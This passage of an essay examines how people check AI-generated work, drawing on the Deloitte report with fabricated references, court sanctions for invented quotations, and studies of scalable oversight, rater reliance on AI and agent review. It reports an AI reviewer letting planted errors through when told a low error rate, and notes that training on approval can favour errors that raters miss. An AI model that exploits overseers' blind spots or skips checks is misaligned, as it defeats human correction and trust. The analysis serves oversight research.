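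On 22 August a journalist asked the department about works that did not exist, including two books credited to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had raised the alarm. Deloitte prepared a statement that it stood by its work and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter the same day, it told the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, and offered replacements. The report had cited one of the non-existent books six times, with page numbers each time. Deloitte kept the claims and found a source for them afterwards, proposing to replace all six citations with the same real book chapter, which Crawford had co-written.

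Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. This error was harder to explain away as a mismatched title. A senior official demanded a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the corrected report before delivering it.

Someone, apparently in the department, also went through the references line by line in a spreadsheet and marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". The final report alone had 141 footnotes. The check was inconsistent. Deloitte had repeatedly given the wrong number for a Commonwealth Ombudsman report, and the checker flagged the mistake in three footnotes but marked the same reference as accurate in two others.

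The department published a revised version on 3 October. Deloitte had by then admitted using AI, according to Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), and had deleted a dozen references to Crawford's non-existent works. Deloitte's internal review attributed the problems to human error and reached no conclusion on whether misuse of AI had caused them. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The department replaced the report again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

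Because Deloitte's report contained a few invented references, readers can't tell which of its findings are safe without checking them. Deloitte may be right that the errors left them intact. Both versions described widespread faults in DEWR's system, including poor documentation and undetected defects. But DEWR warned the firm in a letter, *Targeted Compliance Framework*, that the errors could undermine the substance and credibility of the whole review.

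Deloitte refunded the government A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release that reports figures given to a Senate hearing. The refund was about 22% of the contract price. In a companion document, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte had disclaimed any duty of care to readers other than the government. An error in the review could therefore affect jobseekers whose payments depended on the system, and they would have no obvious claim against the people who made the error.

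### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little power to prevent the failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it.

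Two separate things went wrong in the CorMedix case. False quotations got into a draft, and the draft got onto the docket. The intern, probably the least powerful person in the office, could have prevented the first by obeying the rule against ChatGPT or by looking up the quotations. Neals wrote that he had acted to address "the student intern's conduct that resulted in the mistake", but he did not say who was responsible for the second, or that the intern had any part in it. A judge's office reviews drafts because beginners make mistakes, with or without AI.

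The concept therefore fits only part of the case. The intern deserved some blame for the research, but blaming the intern for the published order would excuse whoever released it without review. Neals addressed the release too, describing it as human error and changing his review procedure. He did not name the intern, so most of the public embarrassment fell on Neals himself.

The concept of a moral crumple zone fits Mostafavi much less well. He chose the tools, had the expertise to check their output, and could have decided not to file the briefs. A clearer example would be Romanchuk and Bondar's reviewer, who has to approve more code changes than anyone could read. Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone depends on whether they had the time, knowledge and authority to stop the error, and their signature doesn't show whether they did.

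### Signing for the work

Courts have mostly responded by applying an old principle to AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who signs and files a document vouches that its legal arguments have a proper basis (Administrative Office of the US Courts, 2025), and a judge can penalise filings that fall short. In Noland, the California Court of Appeal said more specifically that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source, just as a careful lawyer would check a junior colleague's work.

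The rule puts the burden on the sender, but signing an unread brief takes no more effort than signing a checked one. The rule makes people check only if they fear the consequences of not checking. If a lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour and each quotation takes three minutes to check, the rate in the 40-claim memo example, checking 23 quotations costs $460. That expense is justified if skipping the check carries more than a 4.6% chance of a $10,000 fine. If each quotation takes 15 minutes, the cost is $2,300 and the threshold is 23%. Checking Deloitte's 141 footnotes at three minutes each would take about seven hours, a small expense compared with its refund.

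Checking was cheap compared with the penalty, at least at the faster rate, so weak penalties are probably not the whole explanation. Mostafavi said he did not know about the danger, and the judges believed him. The threat of a fine cannot deter people from a risk they don't know about, but they can learn of the risk from news of someone else's fine. The judges said they were publishing their opinion as a warning. That publicity may do more good than the $10,000 fine, especially among lawyers who would check if they knew about the risk.

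It is too early to tell from the later cases whether the warning worked. In November 2025, the California Court of Appeal (2025) applied Noland to another lawyer, Jeffrey Grotke, and found that he had failed to show why it should not penalise him for fabricated authority. Its account of his citations begins with a petition from May 2024, well over a year before the Noland decision. Because courts take so long to rule, sanctions would keep appearing for some time even if lawyers had changed their habits.

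Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves. They have perhaps the most to gain from AI, because they can't afford or find a lawyer, but they are less able than lawyers to recognise a misquoted case and may not have access to a good legal database. The rule makes them responsible for checks they may not know how to make, and a strict version could discourage people with good claims from going to court.

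Judges face different consequences. The Administrative Office's temporary guidance advises anyone who uses AI to verify the output independently, and states that judges remain accountable. In a speech in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley contrasted the lawyers whom courts had fined or removed from cases with judges who attributed their own errors to staff. "Apparently, some judges think accountability runs only one way," he said. The two judges answered his questions and tightened their procedures. But the parties who found the errors had to rely on the judge who issued the faulty order to correct it, and neither judge mentioned compensating them for the work.

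Fines, refunds and the paper rejections that conferences impose on careless reviewers all come after the damage. Wingate's printed-cases rule instead requires his staff to produce evidence of a check before the work moves on. A court could ask lawyers for something similar, such as a copy of the passage behind each quotation. This would add little work for a lawyer who had read the cases, and the court and the other side would not have to find them. Someone with legal training would still have to judge whether the passage supports the lawyer's argument.

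### Open-source projects and Wikipedia

An open-source project can't fine a stranger who submits bad code, and the stranger may not have a professional reputation to lose, but the project can refuse to review the code. LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to understand what they submit, including anything an AI wrote for them. The Microsoft employees wanted much the same from their colleagues.

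It is easier to test whether contributors understand a change than whether they have checked it. A reviewer can ask why the change handles an error in a particular way, and a contributor who has no idea will often give that away. But the reviewer has to read enough of the code to ask a good question, and the contributor can pass the question to an AI and return its answer, as some code reviewers complained that their colleagues did. A rule requiring understanding is most useful for ending a review early, because once a contributor has failed to explain one part of a change, the reviewer can close it without having to find an error in the rest.

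Requiring contributors to be able to explain their changes excludes people who could produce a useful change with AI but could not explain it. The project therefore loses some correct changes along with the bad ones. Beginners are hurt most, since many programmers learn by working on code they only partly understand. An experienced developer who uses AI just as heavily can easily meet this requirement.

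Some projects accept contributions only from people they already know. This lets them again use reputation as an easy way to judge how careful a contributor is likely to be, and it firmly limits the volume of work. But it doesn't make the remaining contributors check more, and they can also send code they haven't read. It also shuts out newcomers because of other people's carelessness. Since experienced reviewers start as newcomers, the project may later have too few of them.

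Wikipedia has long accepted work from strangers, and its verifiability policy requires whoever adds material, or restores it after someone else has removed it, to show that a reliable published source supports it. Other editors may remove an unsourced claim without first proving it false, which can take far longer than writing it. If an AI produces 40 plausible claims without sources, an editor can delete them in a minute instead of spending an afternoon refuting them.

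The policy applies regardless of how someone wrote the text, so editors need not guess whether AI was involved. But an invented book with an author, a publisher and page numbers appears to satisfy the requirement, and somebody has to search for the book to find out that it doesn't exist. Deloitte's report would have looked well sourced by this standard until Rudge examined the sources. The rule makes the sender supply sources, but the recipient may still have to check them.

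Wikipedia's sourcing rule also excludes true claims that nobody has published. A person may know more about a community's oral traditions than is in any available book, yet have nothing acceptable to cite. Wikipedia accepts this loss because its readers and editors mostly cannot judge one another's expertise.

The three approaches suit different relationships between sender and recipient. Sanctions work only if the recipient can identify and penalize the sender. A test of understanding requires a reviewer with enough expertise to ask the questions. A rule on sources works without an identifiable sender or an expert reviewer, as long as reliable sources exist and someone occasionally looks them up.

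### Why the cases cannot give an error rate

All four failures became public because somebody caught them, and each involved a fault that is unusually easy to prove. A reader can check whether a quotation appears in a court decision. The defendants in the CorMedix case were well placed to notice statements they had never made, and an academic in a small field may know that a colleague never wrote a particular book. Misuse of a real source is harder to prove. Deloitte's report cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney but got its title wrong. The journalist said in an enquiry that Carney had argued against the kind of approach Deloitte cited him to support, while Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic". Probably nobody would have looked if the title had been right, and even after someone did, the two sides disagreed about whether there was an error.

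Some false citations become harder to catch as they pass from one document to another. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026), written by a lawyer at the California Court of Appeal, describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by appearing in real legal documents. Someone who finds a case in a genuine court order has more reason to believe it is real than someone who gets it from a chatbot. The CorMedix order stayed on the docket for 23 days, and Neals said he removed it partly so that nobody would cite it. The judges in Noland likewise warned of fabrications that people circulate and believe until they "become 'fact' and 'law' in some minds".

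Official records are incomplete. The Administrative Office knows of incidents involving AI only anecdotally and does not track them systematically nationwide. It collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy cases. Even a complete list of sanctions would omit errors that nobody noticed or that the parties quietly corrected.

The number of sanctions for fabricated citations doesn't show how common such citations are. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year and 20 lead to sanctions. If courts catch half of all faulty briefs, 40 briefs, or 0.4%, were faulty. If courts catch one in ten, 200 were, or 2%. Sanctions could also double the next year because lawyers became more careless, because more of them used AI, or because judges who had read about Noland started looking up citations.

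## What the evidence means for scalable oversight

A false quotation in a court filing mainly affects one case, but when developers train a model on people's judgements of AI output, an error those people miss can spread further, because the model learns to produce more of what they wrongly approved. Scalable oversight methods aim to prevent this even where people could not judge the work unaided. They change who looks for errors, but each still depends on a person doing part of the job carefully.

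### Where each scheme puts the work

Developers who use rating for training pay people to score or compare a model's outputs, then train the model to produce the kind that scored well. In AI critique, AI systems point out flaws in an output, and in debate they argue for opposing answers. A person judges the result in both cases. With escalation, an AI reviews everything and passes only the doubtful cases to people.

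| Scheme | Who looks for errors | What people do | What it assumes about their effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for training | Paid raters | Score the outputs | Each score rests on a real check |
| AI critique and debate | AI systems | Judge the criticisms or arguments | Judges weigh the arguments instead of siding with the AI they expect to be right |
| AI review with escalation | An AI reviewer | Check the cases it passes up | People stay careful when they see only doubtful cases |

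A careless score looks the same as a careful one in the training data. Debate uses AI to do much of the searching for errors that people would otherwise do, but it works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Escalation saves the most human time, but the AI must be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong, because nobody reviews the answers it is confident about.

### Adding human raters to an AI fact-checker

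In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested escalation. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to users. Skilled raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

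The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6% of the sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and people had to rate 85% fewer sentences than if they had rated them all. The gain may be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked well on these same sentences.

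These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 were in sentences that no person would have seen under this scheme. Even perfect human raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of giving raters AI help, with about 72 people in each experiment. The table shows how often raters were right on the doubtful sentences.

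| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong, so it produced no significant gain overall. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Some raters also saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a short debate. They did about as well as people with no help, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

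When 264 people rated the doubtful sentences with the evidence in front of them, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because people from earlier experiments could take part again, while the unassisted ratings used for comparison came from the first round. In a later round, unassisted raters were individually right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy. By then, showing raters the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Raters had also slowed from about 25 ratings an hour in the first round to 13 in the last, so they may have improved partly by taking more time.

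### Judges who already know the model's answer

A fact-checker can often settle a question by opening a web page. When a question needs expertise, the judge has less to go on, and the model's answer may carry more weight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told people that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

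In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model was wrong.

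In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had previously got the question wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways. Such questioning is real oversight, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it may fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

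In the second study, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer to each, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, for a total of up to about 1,700 hours. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers were 73% accurate with the suggestions and 74% without, and they would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer unread.

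People became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some use. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The effect persisted when later participants were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

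Ten other people answered the same questions without seeing the model's answers, and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing a model's answer may therefore make weak judges more accurate and strong judges less accurate, moving both towards the model's own accuracy. But this is more a reason for a larger experiment than a finding, because the group had only ten people and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

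In an earlier, more encouraging result, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people were right less often when they continued the conversation past one exchange. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the chatbot doesn't.

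GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, but stronger models make this problem harder. If a model is right 98% of the time, a judge who accepts everything will score 98%, and one who tries to find the errors has to be very good to do any better.

### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent leaves a record of its steps, which should in principle make its work easier to check than a bare answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

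In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked sensible, and an agent can misread a price while carrying out a sensible plan.

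The third study compared the full record with and without the checklist. With the checklist, people found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with it and 73% without, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases, so the slight gain came entirely from no longer rejecting right answers.

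When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The researchers ticked off requirements based on the agent's own account, so any requirement it mistakenly reported as met got a green tick. A developer who measured only speed and user satisfaction would probably have judged the new display a success.

### Raters who hand the rating to an AI

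Developers pay human raters partly for judgements that do not come from an AI, but raters can save time by asking one. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The task was to write rather than to rate, and language models have improved greatly since then.

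In newer evidence from peer review, more than a fifth of the ICML reviewers surveyed under the ban admitted using AI, although they had professional reputations to protect. A rater paid per item has less to lose and a stronger reason to hurry, though a company can monitor a rater's screen more easily than a conference can monitor a professor's. Recchia and colleagues banned chatbots in their second study and had participants record their screens.

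A rater who consults an AI may become more accurate, as the people who saw quoted evidence did. Copying the AI without disclosing it is harmful because the rater's agreement then looks like independent confirmation. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people helped because they were right about many of the sentences that were difficult for the AI. If a third of the human verdicts on those sentences had come from an AI as accurate as the fact-checker, accuracy would have fallen from 71.3% to about 67.7%, and a third of the benefit of escalation would have been lost.

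### Whether AI reviewers check more reliably

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired or worry about offending a colleague, still checks less when it expects few errors. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours.

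Lijo gave it 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error. When he told it the true error rate, 30%, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts and let a wrong figure through in nine of the 12 that contained an error.

The result resembles automation complacency but has a different cause. Checking all nine figures was counted as taking 27 minutes, while the expected loss from not checking, at an error rate of 3%, was only 18 minutes. The reviewer made a sensible decision based on false information. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, whereas people in the circuit-board experiment uncovered almost all of each board and still missed defects. An employer can't make people notice what they are looking at, but can instruct an AI to look up every figure and count the lookups.

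In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the AI to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of them it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Removing the figure might work better than warning about it. A company may cause the same problem without lying, by passing on an error rate that it measured on easier work or with an older model.

This was a small study of one model, with planted errors that a lookup could always expose. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judgement on a question that a lookup can't settle. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences.

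The researchers often disagreed at first. Their estimated agreement rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the study kept only judgements they were strongly confident about. The test used only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of these pairs, with a margin of error of roughly ten points, so it may have done little better than chance.

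The comparison favours humans, because human preferences define the right answers and the researchers kept the cases that people found clearest. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. Still, almost no model clearly beat chance, and even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other tasks, scored near it.

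AI agents do much better when someone can measure success. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception, and that their best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Those agents could test each idea against a score. Someone choosing between research proposals has no such score, so people are likely to keep doing that part of the checking for longer.

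### How AI checking can reduce the total burden

The optimistic view is that AI will take over most of the checking and make the rest easier. Lijo also offers a model that shows when this would happen. A worker checks AI drafts, each of which contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, finding it takes *κ* minutes on average. An escaped error costs *c* minutes later on, and repairing one in time costs *R*. A worker who knows *q* and wants to minimise the total cost should check for

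*κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the worker checks until the share of drafts with an escaped error falls to *q*†, however good the AI is. The table uses Lijo's example, in which an escaped error results in 600 lost minutes and a repair takes ten, and adds a case in which errors are twice as easy to find.

| Time to find an error | Checking time if 10% of drafts are wrong | Checking time if 1% are wrong | Drafts with an escaped error, in both cases |
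|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2.5 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 0.42% |

In this model, a more accurate AI saves the worker a great deal of time, but just as many errors escape until the AI is accurate enough that the worker stops checking it. Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. It also saves time when errors are common, but makes a little more checking worthwhile when they are rare. The model assumes every minute of searching is equally productive, and Lijo shows that the exact pattern changes without this assumption.

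It also assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the worker thinks only 1% are, the worker spends 11.5 minutes less checking each draft, but the extra errors that escape increase the total time lost by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor adds only seven minutes of unnecessary checking. A supervisor who is unsure of an AI's error rate should therefore lean towards a higher estimate.

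*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much an AI can do to make its own work easier to check. Four models did six kinds of document work common in financial services, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling accounts. Ahuja then calculated what share of the output a person would have to review, starting with the least certain items, so that no more than 1% of the output remained wrong.

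| What the AI had to do | Accuracy | Share a person must review | Setups that stayed within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cite sources and state its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, then check its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The 100% figure follows from the method, since a reviewer who doesn't know which items are doubtful can't safely skip any. Citations and stated confidence halved the review work without making the AI more accurate. The extra self-check took nearly twice as long to run as citing and stating confidence alone, and reduced the work only slightly further.

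The 49% average probably combines very different results across tasks. The models made no mistakes when extracting fixed fields, so a reviewer could skip checking nearly all of that work. When they summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for separating right claims from wrong ones. Three of the 20 setups also exceeded the error limit, and a company wouldn't know this unless it kept checking some of the work the AI was sure about.

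Some AI checking only adds expense. When Lijo had a cheaper model write 140 briefs without planted errors, it made no errors. The AI reviewer checked every figure in the 20 briefs it received and corrected nothing. This arrangement cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone. But the sums are tiny. The whole study of more than 500 AI sessions would have cost $9.27 at list prices, so a company can run a lot of unnecessary AI checks for less than the cost of an hour of a skilled person's time.

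The optimistic case is therefore strong for work that can be checked against a source, a test or a score, and for tasks where the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right. It is weaker for choosing research directions and for errors an AI makes with confidence.

### Review inside the AI companies

The companies that develop these models also depend on them. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, from Anthropic's securities filing, that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026).

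Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's figures show how much of the code a person reads. If a colleague had spent an hour reviewing each Anthropic engineer's daily output in 2024, reading it as closely now would take 45 hours a day. Anthropic must therefore rely on automated review, read most changes much less closely, or both, as the software company that aimed to double its output did on a smaller scale. At Google DeepMind, a person who steers a change knows its purpose, which helps in checking it, but steering is not an independent review.

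A company might decide that some kinds of AI-written change no longer need a human reader. According to Lijo, to be 95% confident that fewer than one change in *n* is faulty, the company would need to check about 3 × *n* changes thoroughly and find no faults. A limit of one in 100 requires about 300 checks, and one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. The checks would have to cover the same kind of work, and strictly the company should repeat them whenever it changes the model, which is expensive when new models are released often.

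An AI company has more reason to check its code than someone who sends a colleague a careless memo, because the company is usually the first to suffer when the code fails. This reason is weaker when a fault affects how a model behaves after release, since customers and the public then bear much of the harm. Raters and reviewers inside the company are the ones who could detect such a fault early, but they may be relying on an earlier version of the same model.

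### What a laboratory can do that an office cannot

Many of the failures in offices come from arrangements that a laboratory can change. The recipient of a memo did not ask to check it, has other work to do, and earns nothing for finding an error. A laboratory can appoint someone to judge AI output, pay them, limit how much they review, and give them feedback on their performance. Findings that people leave the checking to a colleague, or hide their use of AI for fear of losing colleagues' respect, may therefore be a poor guide to well-run oversight.

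The tendency to follow a machine that is usually right is more likely to carry over to scalable oversight. It appeared among paid raters, freelancers with a bonus for accuracy, and technology workers who knew that researchers were studying them, so payment alone did not eliminate it. A laboratory can also blind judges to the AI's answer, either by asking for their own answer first or by showing them only the AI's evidence. The fact-checking results support this, though only for raters who still had something to learn from the evidence.

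Sentinel items avoid incentive collapse and are easier to use in a laboratory than in an office, but whoever plants an error has to know the right answer. Scalable oversight is meant to supervise work that people can't reliably judge, and for some of that work nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can test judges on questions that the judges find hard but experts have settled, as Recchia and colleagues did. They then have to assume that the same judges will behave similarly on questions that no expert can settle.

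Training a model on human approval can also make oversight harder, because it rewards any error that raters fail to notice and so can favour the mistakes that people are worst at catching. A rater who misses one error in ten at the start of training may miss a larger share by the end, even if they are just as careful. Offices mostly do not have this problem, because a careless colleague's mistakes are usually not designed to get past the reader.
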